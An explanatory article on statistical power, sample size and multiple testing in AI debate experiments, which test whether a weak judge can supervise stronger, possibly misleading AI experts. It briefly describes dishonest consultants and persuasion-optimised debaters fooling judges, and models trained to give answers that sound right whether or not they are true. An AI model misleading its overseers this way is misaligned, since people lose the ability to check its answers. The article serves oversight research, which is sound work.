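# Sample Size and Multiple Testing in AI Debate Experiments

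## What debate experiments test and why their data run short

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than the people who check them. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, reads the argument and picks an answer. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, described it as a zero-sum game in which each debater tries only to win the judge's verdict. A developer could train systems on this game by rewarding the winner, without an answer key. Their case rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that holds, the judge only has to recognise a flaw once the opposing debater has pointed it out, and honest argument becomes the winning strategy.

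Irving and colleagues treated the claim as an empirical one that could hold for some questions and judges and fail for others. Because most AI systems in 2018 were still weaker than the humans who would judge them, they gave the debaters information that the judge could not see, using an advantage in knowledge as a stand-in for an advantage in reasoning. Many later experiments kept that arrangement. They mostly measure judge accuracy, the share of judgments that pick the correct answer. A judgment is one judge's final decision on one question under one condition.

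### One session

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) ran debates between people, most of them competitive debaters from New York University. Each debate is about a question from QuALITY, a dataset of reading-comprehension questions about long texts. The text is a science-fiction story about 28,000 characters long, and only the debaters can read it. The judge sees the question and two answers, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. Each debater defends one of the answers, assigned at random.

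The judge first estimates how likely each answer is to be correct. Because the judge doesn't know the story, these estimates start near even, and in 91% of the debates they were between 45% and 55%. Both debaters then write opening statements without seeing each other's. After that, the debaters and the judge take turns. A debater has 750 characters per turn, up to 250 of which can be quoted from the story, and the software highlights real quotations so that the judge can trust them. After each round, the judge updates the probabilities and either stops or accepts a small penalty to hear more.

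The judge's score is log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the probability the judge finally gives to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who continues twice and ends at 80% on the right answer scores about −0.42. Ending at 80% on the wrong answer scores about −2.42, so overstating confidence lowers the judge's expected score. The human debates took 2.7 rounds on average and revealed about 3.5% of the story. At the end, the experimenters compare the verdict with the answer key and record it as right or wrong. Three people therefore spend a good part of an afternoon producing one data point on accuracy.

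### The usual baseline

An accuracy figure for debate means little alone, since judges might have done as well with less help. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced. In consultancy, a single expert argues for an answer that is wrong half the time, so a judge who always believes the consultant will be right 50% of the time. The judge knows these odds and can question the consultant before deciding. The consultant gets twice the character limit, so the judge has access to as much text per round as in a debate. Consultancy has no opposing expert, and comparing it with debate is meant to show what the opponent adds.

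Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common training method in which people rate a model's outputs and the model learns to produce what they rate highly. If raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, the model learns to give answers that sound right, whether or not they are. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares consultancy to everyday use, where one person decides whether to accept one model's answer.

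Judges in the New York experiment were right in 84% of human debates and 74% of human consultancies. Dishonest consultants fooled them 40% of the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found the same 10-point gap with language models as the experts and people as judges, who were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies.

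Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, object to this baseline because forcing a consultant to defend an answer it would not endorse can make consultancy artificially weak, which makes debate look better by comparison. They instead used "open consultancy", in which the model argues for the answer it produced itself. Debate still led to better verdicts for three of their five pairings of debater and judge models, and made no difference for the other two. The objection is fair when comparing debate with ordinary assistants. It has less force when the concern is an expert that really does mislead, because a consultant forced to defend a wrong answer imitates that case. An experimenter who wants to study both cases needs two baselines, and therefore more judgments.

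### What a task has to satisfy

In 2019 natural-language debate was beyond the AI systems of the day, and Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, proposed running it with people in all three roles. They listed what a suitable task would need:

1. The experimenter knows the true answer independently of the debate.
2. The false answer is plausible, and the judge does not know the truth at the start.
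3. The debaters know more than the judge.
4. A complete proof of the answer would not fit within the debate's length limit.
5. The judge can check at least some facts.
6. Liars do not give themselves away through "tells" such as tone of voice or slow replies.
7. There are enough questions, judges and debaters to reach statistical significance.
8. Optionally, the task touches a known bias, to see whether debate corrects or amplifies it.
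9. Ideally, the task resembles the real questions people would want AI to answer.

On the seventh item, Irving and Askell warned that testing many hypotheses makes it harder to find enough data. An experimenter may have many to test because there are many variations on debate and many ways one might improve judging. They also saw that the items are in tension. A question must be easy enough to have a known answer but hard enough for a false answer to be plausible, which limits the questions an experimenter can use.

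Few questions are suitable in practice. Khan and colleagues used only the hard subset of QuALITY, only science-fiction stories, and only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly and rated unambiguous. That left two sets, of 400 and 291 questions, for model judges. For human judges, each story could appear only once, because a person who has seen one debate about a story already knows some of the plot. This reduced the sets to 153 and 47 questions. Of the 30 human judges recruited, 21 passed the training and test phases.

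Strict filtering doesn't guarantee that every question has a clear right answer, either. The New York debaters, who had read the stories, rated the official answer as arguable or wrong about 13% of the time. Michael and colleagues estimated from those ratings that even a perfect judge would agree with the answer key only about 92.5% of the time, so any protocol can show an improvement only between 50% and roughly 92.5% accuracy.

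Other tasks also run short of data, for different reasons. Elasky and colleagues surveyed benchmarks with checkable answers and found that most were either saturated, meaning that models already solve nearly every problem, or noisily labelled. Their logic task had 120 problems. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known technologies, which they concede no domain expert verified. Several of their model judges were usually right before any debate, GPT-5.2 about 85% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash about 93%, which leaves little room for debate to improve their accuracy. Hiding a source text from the judge avoids this problem, but then the experiment covers only one kind of expertise, having read something that the judge has not.

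Artificial tasks can supply unlimited questions. In a game that Irving and Askell describe, two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, the judge sees only the rectangles they draw, and each debater may reveal one pixel. Each new photograph provides a new question. But the judge can undermine the game by asking both debaters to list details rapidly for fifteen seconds, which is hard for a human liar, and people can already tell cats from dogs without help. Debates between real domain experts address questions worth asking, but suitable debaters may be difficult or expensive to find.

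### How the variants multiply

A variant is one version of the debate rules, the judging procedure, the judges, the debaters or the task, and researchers have changed all of these. Khan and colleagues tested an interactive debate in which the judge can comment after each round. They also built 20 debaters of differing skill from four language models, partly by generating up to 16 candidate arguments and keeping the one that a scoring model rated most persuasive. Elasky and colleagues replaced the second debater with a critic who is free to agree. Irving and Askell asked whether good judges can be identified, whether training helps, and whether teams judge better than individuals. Carro and colleagues studied the question about teams using majority votes, votes weighted by confidence, group discussions and mixed panels of people and models. They ran five human experiments and more than 40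 with model judges.

Design choices in debate experiments interact, so researchers can't vary them one at a time and add up the results. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, more persuasive experts raised judge accuracy under debate but lowered it under consultancy. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a protocol in which the two models work through their disagreement step by step. The collaborative protocol was 6.3% ahead on average with the weakest judge model, and 3.7% and 2.8% behind with stronger ones. A team that tested any one of these judges alone would have drawn the wrong general conclusion about which protocol is better.

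So the experimenter is pushed towards a grid. Here is a modest one:

| Choice | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol | debate, interactive debate, debate with a free critic, disagreement resolution, consultancy | 5 |
| Judge | untrained person, trained person, small model, large model | 4 |
| Debater | skilled person, ordinary model, model optimised for persuasion | 3 |
| Task | reading comprehension, code, logic puzzles, scientific claims | 4 |

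The full grid has 5 × 4 × 3 × 4 = 240 cells. Each of the five protocols has 48 cells, one for each combination of judge, debater and task. Comparing consultancy with the other four protocols in every combination therefore requires 192 comparisons. Testing three ways of combining judges in each cell would increase the grid to 720 cells.

The 413 sessions that Michael and colleagues collected between February and August 2023 would put fewer than two judgments in each of the 240 cells. Detecting a ten-point difference takes a few hundred judgments per arm (one experimental condition, such as debate or consultancy), so the full grid would need tens of thousands. Model judges can supply that many. Carro and colleagues analysed more than 75,000 model decisions, but all of them came from the same 100 pairs of statements.

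### The statistical vocabulary

Even if debate and consultancy were equally good, judges' accuracy would probably differ somewhat between the two arms of an experiment, because questions differ in difficulty and judges sometimes guess. The *null hypothesis* is the assumption that there is no true difference, which here means that both arms would show the same accuracy if the team could collect judgments indefinitely. The *p-value* is the probability, under that assumption, of a gap at least as large as the one observed. Michael and colleagues compared 154 human debates with 96 human consultancies and found a ten-point gap in favor of debate, with a p-value of 0.04. If the opponent made no difference, about one experiment in 25 of that size would produce a gap at least that large by luck (assuming that the sessions are independent of one another). The p-value does not directly measure how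 likely the null hypothesis is, although people often misread 0.04 as a 4% chance that debate does not work.

The *significance level* is a threshold that the experimenter sets beforehand, by convention usually 0.05. A result with a p-value below it counts as statistically significant. A *false positive* is a significant result where no true difference exists. For example, a team might give some of its judges a useless checklist and get p = 0.03 because those judges happened to draw easier questions. At a level of 0.05, about one useless variant in 20 produces a false positive, so the 192 comparisons of the grid would yield about ten even if no protocol differed from consultancy.

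A *confidence interval* gives a range for the true difference. If an experiment were repeated many times, about 95% of the 95% intervals calculated from it would contain the true value. For the New York comparison, a standard calculation from the published percentages and session counts gives an interval of roughly 0 to 20 percentage points. Debate may have improved results a lot or hardly at all, and the p-value alone doesn't show how wide that range is.

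*Power* is the probability that a test detects a true difference of a stated size. If debate raises accuracy by ten points, an experiment with 80% power for that difference has a four-in-five chance of reaching significance. The human experiment by Carro and colleagues had ten cells, one for each combination of five protocols and two kinds of judge (those who began with a correct general belief about the topic and those who began with a false one). Before recruiting, they calculated that they needed at least 200 people, or 20 per cell, to have 80% power for a medium-sized interaction between protocol and prior belief at a significance level of 0.05, and they ended up with 507.

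For *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) wrote debates about detective stories and added one of four rhetorical tricks to one side's speeches: anchoring on an early claim, fallacies, jargon or length. Each of 369 people judged one debate. With all four tricks pooled, the side using a trick gained 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = 0.002). Liu and colleagues then tested each trick separately. They treated the four tests as a *family of tests*, meaning a set over which the experimenter wants to control the chance of a false positive, so each test had to meet a stricter significance threshold. The estimated gains were similar to the pooled gain, between 7.1 and 11.1 points, but none was significant. Even without the stricter threshold, the lowest p-value was 0.052, for length. The plan had allotted only 80 judges to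 each trick, plus 80 who read debates without one.

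## How many judgments one comparison needs

In the detective-story experiment, 80 judges per trick were too few to confirm gains of 7 to 11 points. The number needed depends on the size of the true difference, the spread of individual judgments, the significance level and the power. Experimenters usually follow convention and set the significance level at 5% and the power at 80%. When judgments are simply right or wrong, the spread follows from the accuracy. The remaining quantity, the true difference, is unknown before the experiment.

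The simplest calculation also assumes that judgments are independent, meaning that whether one is correct doesn't help predict whether another is. Real judgments share questions, stories, judges and debaters. One confusing story can make a dozen judgments less accurate. Each extra judgment then adds less information than the calculation assumes, so the calculation gives only the minimum number needed.

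### The smallest difference worth detecting

Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, advises planning an experiment to detect the smallest change that would alter a decision, regardless of the difference the experimenter hopes to report. Debate costs more than consultancy because it needs a second expert. A developer might decide that five extra points of accuracy would justify that cost but two would not. The experiment should then be large enough to detect a five-point difference, even if everyone expects fifteen.

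A small pilot is an unreliable way to choose the difference to plan for, because the gap it shows can be far from the true one. Suppose a team collects 20 judgments per arm and finds 16 right under debate and 12 under consultancy, or 80% against 60%. For a gap that size, the standard formula gives 79 judgments per arm. But if the true accuracies are 79% and 74%, the standard error of the pilot's gap (the typical distance between the observed gap and the true one) is about 13 points, and roughly one pilot in six will show a gap of 20 points or more. A team that then runs 79 judgments per arm has about a 12% chance of detecting the real five-point difference.

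Selection makes this worse, since teams tend to drop ideas with dull pilot results and pursue those with exciting ones. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, warn that preliminary results interesting enough to act on are probably biased towards unrealistically large effects. A pilot can still show whether judges understand the instructions and give a rough figure for accuracy in the baseline arm.

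Gelman and Carlin also object to planning around the smallest important difference, because the true difference may be smaller still, and the experiment will then probably miss it. They prefer to start from a plausible effect size based on outside evidence. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, a 2026 reply to their article, defends the usual practice, arguing that researchers should not be interested in effects too small to matter. The reply seems right for a developer choosing a protocol, provided the developer is honest about which differences matter. A team that can afford only 80 judgments per arm might decide that only 20-point differences matter because its sample is too small to reliably detect smaller ones.

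Outside evidence is still useful for checking whether the target is realistic. Gelman, Krefman and colleagues (2026) suggest thinking about the distribution of effects before guessing the average. For example, a new rule might let the judge interrupt the debaters. It can't help on questions that judges already get right, and it may not help where the story is hopelessly ambiguous. If it matters for a fifth of the questions and raises accuracy on those by 25 percentage points, the average gain is five points. Someone who began by picturing debates where the rule worked well would probably have guessed a higher average.

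### Separate questions in each arm

Suppose the two arms use different questions and different judges, and their true accuracies are *p*₁ and *p*₂. A single right-or-wrong judgment has variance *p*(1 − *p*), so with *n* judgments per arm, the standard error of the observed difference in accuracy is √([*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / *n*).

A two-sided test at the 5% level calls the observed difference significant when it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed one would fall short half the time. For 80% power the true difference has to sit another 0.84 standard errors further out, about 2.8 in all. Setting it equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for *n* gives:

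*n* per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The squared term is about 7.85. The accuracies in the New York experiment were 74% and 84%, which give variances of 0.1924 and 0.1344. The required sample size is 7.85 × 0.3268 / 0.01, which rounds up to 257 judgments per arm.

| True accuracies | Difference | Judgments per arm | Both arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 80% | 20 points | 79 | 158 |
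| 74% and 84% | 10 points | 257 | 514 |
| 74% and 79% | 5 points | 1,125 | 2,250 |
| 74% and 76% | 2 points | 7,355 | 14,710 |

The formula divides by the square of the difference, so halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of judgments needed. Detecting the ten-point difference with 90% power takes 344 judgments per arm. The formula also uses an approximation that slightly underestimates the number needed in small samples, and a common correction adds about 20 judgments per arm to the 257.

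The number of judgments needed also depends on the starting accuracy. Detecting a ten-point improvement takes 385 judgments per arm from 50% but only 150 from 84%, because results vary less when nearly everyone is right. Debate experiments benefit little from this because their accuracy has so little room to rise. If flaws in the answer key cap measured accuracy at about 92.5%, as the New York team estimated, a better version of debate can gain at most 8.5 points over the 84% that ordinary debate achieved. Detecting a rise from 84% to 89%, more than half of that possible gain, takes 730 judgments per arm. Comparing one version of debate with another is therefore likely to take many more judgments than comparing debate with consultancy.

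The budget often fixes the number of judgments, and a team can then calculate the *minimum detectable difference*, the smallest true difference that an experiment of that size would detect with the chosen power. With consultancy at 74%, it is about 20 percentage points for 50 judgments per arm, 15 points for 100, 11 for 200, 7 for 500 and 5 for 1,000. With 100 judgments per arm, a team would miss a true ten-point improvement more often than it would detect it.

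Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, made this comparison for GLUE, a popular collection of language-understanding tests. One of its test sets had 147 questions, and they estimated that it could reliably detect improvements of about 5.3 points. Papers claiming a new record on that set reported an average gain of 1.7. They also describe a method for designs that no formula fits:

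1. Assume a true difference and whatever else affects the results.
2. Generate thousands of artificial experiments on those assumptions.
3. Run the planned test on each.
4. Count how often it finds a significant difference in the right direction.

That share is the power. The method also works when judgments are not independent, provided that the artificial data include the dependence.

### The same question in both arms

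In an unpaired experiment, the harder questions may end up in one arm by chance. A paired design prevents this by using every question in both arms. One judge decides each question after a debate, and a different judge, who has not seen the question, decides it after a consultancy.

Each question then gives a pair of judgments. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired right-or-wrong outcomes, uses only the pairs in which one judge is right and the other is wrong. Let *a* be the share of pairs in which only the debate judge is right, and *b* the share in which only the consultancy judge is right. The difference in accuracy is *d* = *a* − *b*, and the share of pairs the test uses is *s* = *a* + *b*. If only the debate judge is right in 14% of pairs and only the consultancy judge is right in 4%, then *d* is 10 percentage points and *s* is 18%.

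To get the sample size, score each pair +1 if it favours debate, −1 if it favours consultancy and 0 if the judges agree. The average score is the difference in accuracy. With no true difference, the variance of one pair's score is *s*. With a true difference of *d*, it is *s* − *d*². The test sets its threshold using the variance for no difference, while the actual results scatter with the other variance, so 80% power requires

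*d* = 1.96 × √(*s*/*n*) + 0.84 × √((*s* − *d*²)/*n*)

and solving for the number of pairs gives

*n* = [1.96 × √*s* + 0.84 × √(*s* − *d*²)]² / *d*²

For a ten-point difference, the formula gives 139 pairs (278 judgments) with 18% disagreement and 202 pairs (404 judgments) with 26%, compared with 514 judgments for the unpaired design. A worked example by Card and colleagues agrees with the formula. For two AI models that differ by two points in accuracy and disagree on 10% of questions, the formula gives about 1,960 pairs. Their simulations put the power at about 25% with 500 questions and nearly 80% with 2,000.

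Pairing saves more judgments when the questions that are hard in one arm are also hard in the other. Jarmak explains this through the covariance, a measure of how much two sets of scores vary together. The variance of a paired difference is the sum of the two arms' variances minus twice their covariance. If judges get the same questions wrong in both arms, the covariance is large, and subtracting it removes much of the noise.

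If there is no such carry-over, judges who are right 74% and 84% of the time will disagree on about 34% of questions by chance alone. The paired design then needs 262 pairs, or 524 judgments, which is no fewer than the unpaired design needs. It still halves the number of questions, since each is judged twice, and that may justify using it when suitable questions are scarce.

A disagreement rate as low as 18% requires questions that vary greatly in difficulty. Suppose that four-fifths of them are easy, with judges right 98% of the time under debate and 88% under consultancy. On the remaining fifth, judges are right only 28% and 18% of the time. The overall accuracies are then 84% and 74%, and the disagreement rate is 18%. So judges must be wrong most of the time, under either protocol, on one question in five. Questions with a faulty official answer lower disagreement, because a judge who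 reasons well about them is marked wrong under both protocols. But much of what decides a verdict differs between the two sessions, including who is judging, how skilled the debaters are and which passage someone quotes, and this raises disagreement back towards 34%.

Experimenters rarely know the figure in advance. A pilot of 50 pairs estimates it with a standard error of about six points, which is too large to tell 18% from 26%. Planning for the higher figure is safer.

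Pairing can also fail entirely. Jarmak describes planning a paired comparison of programming systems and then discovering that one arm altered the code before presenting it, so the two arms had different tasks under the same label. The equivalent mistake in a debate experiment would be to give debate judges an easier wrong answer to reject than consultancy judges get. The analysis also needs the individual pairs. A team that records only the two overall percentages can't tell which judgments were paired, and a question judged in only one arm contributes nothing to McNemar's test.

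### Why significant results from small experiments are too large

An experiment with low power often misses real effects, and it also tends to overstate the ones it detects. Suppose that the true accuracies are again 74% and 84% and a team collects 114 unpaired judgments per arm. Its power is 46%, about what the New York experiment had for a difference of this size. The standard error is about 5.4 points, so the observed gap must reach roughly 10.5 points to be significant (the exact threshold depends on the test), which is more than the true gap of 10 points. Every significant result in favour of debate therefore overstates the benefit, and a team that measured the gap correctly would have to report a nonsignificant result.

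Gelman and Carlin call this a *type M error*, with M for magnitude. They measure it with the exaggeration ratio, the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true difference. At 80% power the ratio is 1.12, which is too small to be much of a concern. They say exaggeration becomes a problem when power falls to about 50%. At 46% power, a normal approximation gives a ratio of about 1.5.

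| Judgments per arm | Power for a true 10-point difference | Average significant estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 24% | 21 points |
| 114 | 46% | 15 points |
| 257 | 80% | 11 points |

The exaggerated estimate can then make the next experiment too small. A second team that plans for a 15-point gain will calculate that it needs only 102 judgments per arm. If the true gain is ten points, its experiment will have 42% power and will probably fail to replicate the finding. Readers may then conclude that debate doesn't work, when the original estimate was just too high.

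Gelman and Carlin also define a *type S error*, a significant result with the wrong sign. This error is very rare when the true difference is ten points, even with 50 judgments per arm, but it is more common when the difference is small. If debate helps by two points and a team collects 100 judgments per arm, its power is about 6%. Nearly one in five of its significant results would favour consultancy, and the average significant estimate would be about seven times too large.

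*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that these ratios have limited use because they depend on an assumed true effect, and a sceptic can always assume a tiny one and call any finding exaggerated. The paper recommends the critical effect size instead, which is the smallest observed difference that would reach significance. This is 10.5 points in the example with 114 per arm, and a reader can calculate it without assuming a true effect. Anyone who doubts that the true effect of debate could be as large as 10.5 points then has reason to distrust a significant result from that experiment. The ratios still seem useful for planning, when the experimenter has to assume a true difference anyway.

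Researchers should not calculate an experiment's power by treating the gap it observed as the true difference. As Card and colleagues point out, the result is only the p-value in another form. The same objection would apply to the 46% above if the ten-point gap came only from New York. Khan and colleagues found the same gap with AI debaters, which gives the assumption some outside support, though their estimate has its own error.

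### How rarely researchers do the calculation

Debate experiments grew out of research on language technology, a field with little tradition of planning sample sizes. Card and colleagues examined 97 experiments in which people rated or compared the output of AI systems, all from papers at a leading 2019 conference. Of these, 24% reported any significance test. They found one power analysis, described in too little detail for them to tell how it was done. Among the experiments that used rating scales, 69% of comparisons used 100 items or fewer. The most common design, with three raters and 100 items, had adequate power under typical conditions only if the difference was at least a fifth of the whole scale.

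Later work found much the same. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) estimated that, for summaries that differed only slightly in quality, a comparison had a power of about 0.20 with 100 samples and about 0.50 with 500. Recent studies at the time typically used 50 to 100. *A Call for Standardization and Validation of Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (2023) found that only two of the 68 papers that used human evaluation to judge rewritten text included any statistical analysis.

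Even hundreds of judgments per system can be too few when the systems are similar. Wei, Kocmi and Federmann (2022), in *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT*, studied 4,004 comparisons between machine-translation systems at Microsoft, with about 600 human judgments per system. Those comparisons could reliably detect differences of two or three points on a 100-point scale, but most of the systems differed by less. The team would have needed at least twice as many judgments for half of the comparisons to reach significance reliably. Statistical methods for reducing noise usually helped only about as much as collecting 20% more judgments.

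The most recent survey is no more encouraging. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) coded 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 by hand and found that very few used a power analysis or reported statistical confidence. They coded leniently, giving credit for any information on a point, but covered only the first human evaluation in each paper. These surveys concern ratings of text quality, and some debate researchers do better. Carro and colleagues, for example, calculated their sample size before recruiting.

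### Verdicts or probabilities

Marking each judgment only as right or wrong discards information, because a judge who is 51% sure of the correct answer counts the same as one who is 99% sure. Many debate experiments already ask judges for probabilities, so an experimenter could compare the average scores of those probabilities instead of accuracy, and might need fewer judgments.

The score should come from a *proper scoring rule*, under which judges expect to do best by stating what they really believe. Two examples are the logarithmic rule from the New York experiment and the Brier score, a common choice that penalizes judges by the squared distance between 1 and the probability they gave the correct answer. For any numerical score, the sample-size formula has the same form as before, with *n* per arm equal to 7.85 times the sum of the two arms' variances, divided by the squared difference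 between their averages.

Whether Brier scores need fewer judgments than verdicts depends on how judges' confidence relates to their accuracy. Suppose that unsure judges say 50% and pick an answer by tossing a coin, while sure judges say 98% and are right 98% of the time. If judges are sure in half of the consultancy sessions and about 71% of the debate sessions, their accuracies are 74% and 84%. The average Brier penalty is 0.25 when they are unsure and about 0.02 when they are sure. The overall averages are therefore 0.135 for consultancy and 0.087 for debate, with variances of about 0.022 and 0.024. The formula then gives 157 judgments per arm for Brier scores and 257 for verdicts. Verdicts need more because the coin tosses add noise to them but don't affect the Brier score.

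In a slightly less clear-cut example, the judges say 55% when unsure and 93% when sure. They are right exactly that often, and their overall accuracies are still 74% and 84%.

| Judges' two levels of confidence | Verdicts | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 98% | 257 per arm | 157 per arm | 266 per arm |
| 55% and 93% | 257 per arm | 263 per arm | 384 per arm |

The Brier score no longer has an advantage over counting verdicts, and the logarithmic score is much worse, because judges occasionally make confident mistakes. Under the logarithmic rule, a judge who puts 93% on the wrong answer scores about −3.8, compared with −0.1 for a typical confident correct answer, so a few such mistakes account for most of the variance. A judge who puts 100% on the wrong answer scores minus infinity, so the experimenter has to cap the permitted probabilities beforehand. Real judges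 often make more confident mistakes because, unlike these hypothetical judges, they overestimate their own reliability.

Accuracy and the Brier score also measure different things. A protocol might make judges more cautious without changing any verdicts, which could improve their average Brier score but not their accuracy. That would help a developer who uses the judge's probabilities, but not one who only rewards the winner. Accuracy is the natural main outcome for testing whether debate makes judges right more often, with the Brier score as a secondary outcome. An experimenter who prefers the Brier score as the main outcome should say so before collecting data, and should not plan for fewer judgments unless earlier data from similar judges show that fewer are enough.

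## Questions, judges and debaters as three separate samples

The sample sizes above assume independent judgments, but experimenters reuse questions, judges and debaters. Five hundred judgments might come from 50 questions, 20 judges and 10 debaters. The precision of the result depends on all four numbers, and the number of judgments often matters least.

### What a general claim covers

A developer who reads that debate makes judges more accurate wants to know whether it would help with questions beyond the team's 50, and with other judges and debaters. The claim therefore concerns three populations, and the team has a sample from each. If its ten debaters happen to argue unusually well, collecting more judgments won't correct the resulting error, because the debaters in every session come from the same ten people.

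Psychologists ran into this problem with words. In *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Clark (1973) criticised researchers who tested people on a list of words and drew conclusions about language in general. Suppose people in an experiment read 20 nouns faster than 20 verbs. With enough readers, the experimenter can be nearly certain of the difference for those 40 words. But a few awkward verbs might account for the whole difference, and another list might show none. The usual tests treated the readers as a *random effect*, meaning a sample from a larger population, and the words as a *fixed effect*, meaning a complete set that any repetition of the experiment would use again.

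In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson simulated experiments of this kind and found that, in extreme cases, tests that ignored one of the two samples produced false positives at least ten times as often as intended. At the 5% level, at least half of all experiments with no true effect would report one.

Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, describe the same error in later psychology and suspect that it explains many failed replications. In one of their examples, a study compares two treatments for depression, and the analysis allows for differences between patients but not between therapists. Debaters are much like those therapists, because a few people deliver the treatment and each session depends on the skill of the person delivering it.

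A team can avoid the problem by claiming only that debate helped the judges it tested on the questions it used, which requires no assumption about a wider population. Most debate papers have titles that imply a broader claim, but the narrow one is enough for some purposes, such as choosing between two protocols for a fixed set of documents that the same staff will review.

### The cost of reusing questions

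Suppose a team collects 300 judgments on 30 questions, ten per question. Some questions are harder than others, so judgments on the same question tend to be right or wrong together. The *intraclass correlation*, written ρ, measures this similarity as the share of the total variance that comes from differences between questions. It ranges from 0, where two judgments on the same question are no more alike than two on different questions, to 1, where all the judgments on a question agree.

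If each judgment has variance σ², the sum of *m* independent judgments has variance *m*σ². Judgments on the same question add a covariance of ρσ² for each of the *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs, so the variance of their sum is *m*σ²[1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]. The factor in brackets is the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

With ten judgments per question and ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 2.8. Dividing the 300 judgments by 2.8 gives an *effective sample size* of about 107, the number of independent judgments that would give an equally precise estimate.

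An experimenter would probably not notice a correlation of 0.2 between judgments on the same question, although it has reduced the effective sample size by almost two-thirds. If judges are right 80% of the time, two judgments on the same question match (both right or both wrong) 74% of the time, compared with 68% for two judgments on different questions.

More judgments on the same 30 questions add little. Three thousand judgments give an effective sample size of about 144, and no number of judgments can raise it above 30/0.2 = 150. Spreading the original 300 judgments over 150 questions, two for each, gives an effective sample size of 250.

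New questions cost more than new judgments, so collecting one judgment per question isn't always the best use of a budget. If preparing a question costs *c* times as much as collecting one judgment on it, the variance for a given budget is lowest with *m* = √(*c*(1 − ρ)/ρ) judgments per question. When a question costs as much as two judgments, this gives about three judgments per question if ρ is 0.2 and about six if ρ is 0.05.

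### Three samples at once

The design effect deals with one kind of cluster. In a debate experiment the clusters overlap, since each judgment belongs to a question, a judge and a debater. Judd and colleagues call samples *crossed* when members of one meet many members of another, as when each judge decides many questions and each question goes to many judges. Suppose the three samples are crossed and each question, judge and debater supplies an equal share of the judgments. The variance of the accuracy in one arm is then approximately

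σ²Q/*q* + σ²J/*j* + σ²D/*d* + σ²E/*n*

Here *q*, *j*, *d* and *n* are the numbers of questions, judges, debaters and judgments. σ²Q is the variance between questions, σ²J between judges and σ²D between debaters. σ²E is the remaining variance, including luck and how a particular judge reacts to a particular question. For simplicity, the formula has one debater term, which represents the combined effect of the two debaters in a debate.

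The following variance components are invented, but they add up to 0.18, the variance of a right-or-wrong judgment at about 76% accuracy. The judge component of 0.01 corresponds to a standard deviation of ten percentage points, so a judge somewhat better than average might be right 86% of the time.

| Source | Variance component | Sample size | Contribution to variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 0.02 | 50 | 0.00040 |
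| Judges | 0.01 | 20 | 0.00050 |
| Debaters | 0.01 | 10 | 0.00100 |
| Remainder | 0.14 | 500 | 0.00028 |
| Total | 0.18 | | 0.00218 |

The standard error is the square root of 0.00218, or 4.7 percentage points. If the 500 judgments were independent, it would be √(0.18/500), or 1.9 points. The experiment therefore gives the same precision as about 83 independent judgments.

Collecting 5,000 judgments from the same questions, judges and debaters lowers the standard error only to 4.4 points. Doubling the number of debaters to 20, with no extra judgments, lowers it to 4.1. Debaters contribute the most to the standard error because there are only ten of them, even though they vary less than the questions do. Doubling all three samples while keeping the total at 500 judgments lowers the standard error to 3.5 points.

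A test that assumes judgments are independent becomes less reliable as more judgments are collected from the same questions, judges and debaters. Suppose debate and consultancy are truly equal and each arm has its own 50 questions, 20 judges and 10 debaters. With 500 judgments per arm, the test would give a false positive in about 43% of experiments. With 5,000 per arm, the rate would rise to about 79%, because the standard error the test assumes shrinks while the true one barely changes.

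Power has a corresponding ceiling. Judd and colleagues extend their 2014 power analysis for experiments in which people respond to a sample of stimuli, such as faces or words. With a fixed number of stimuli, power rises as more people take part, then levels off below 100%. In one of their examples, the true effect is half a standard deviation, each stimulus appears in only one condition, and differences between stimuli make up 30% of the variance. By their formula, the most power such an experiment can reach, however many people take part, is about 20% with eight stimuli and about 70% with 32.

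Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, applied the 2014 method to a word-recognition study with 1,020 participants and 420 words, to see how small the study could have been and still have detected its effect, a 16-millisecond difference in reaction time. They estimated that a study with 40 participants would need about 83 words. With too few words, no number of participants would be enough. They also checked the method by drawing smaller samples from the real data and simulating new results, and found it too optimistic. A debate team with pilot data would do well to run simulations too, especially since right-or-wrong verdicts fit the method's assumptions less closely than reaction times do.

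### Using the same samples in both arms

The calculations so far cover the accuracy of one arm, but experimenters usually want to estimate the difference between two. If the debate and consultancy arms have separate questions, judges and debaters, the variance of the difference is the sum of the two arms' variances. In the invented example, with 500 judgments in each arm, the standard error of the difference is 6.6 points, so the experiment has 80% power only if the true difference is at least about 18.5 points.

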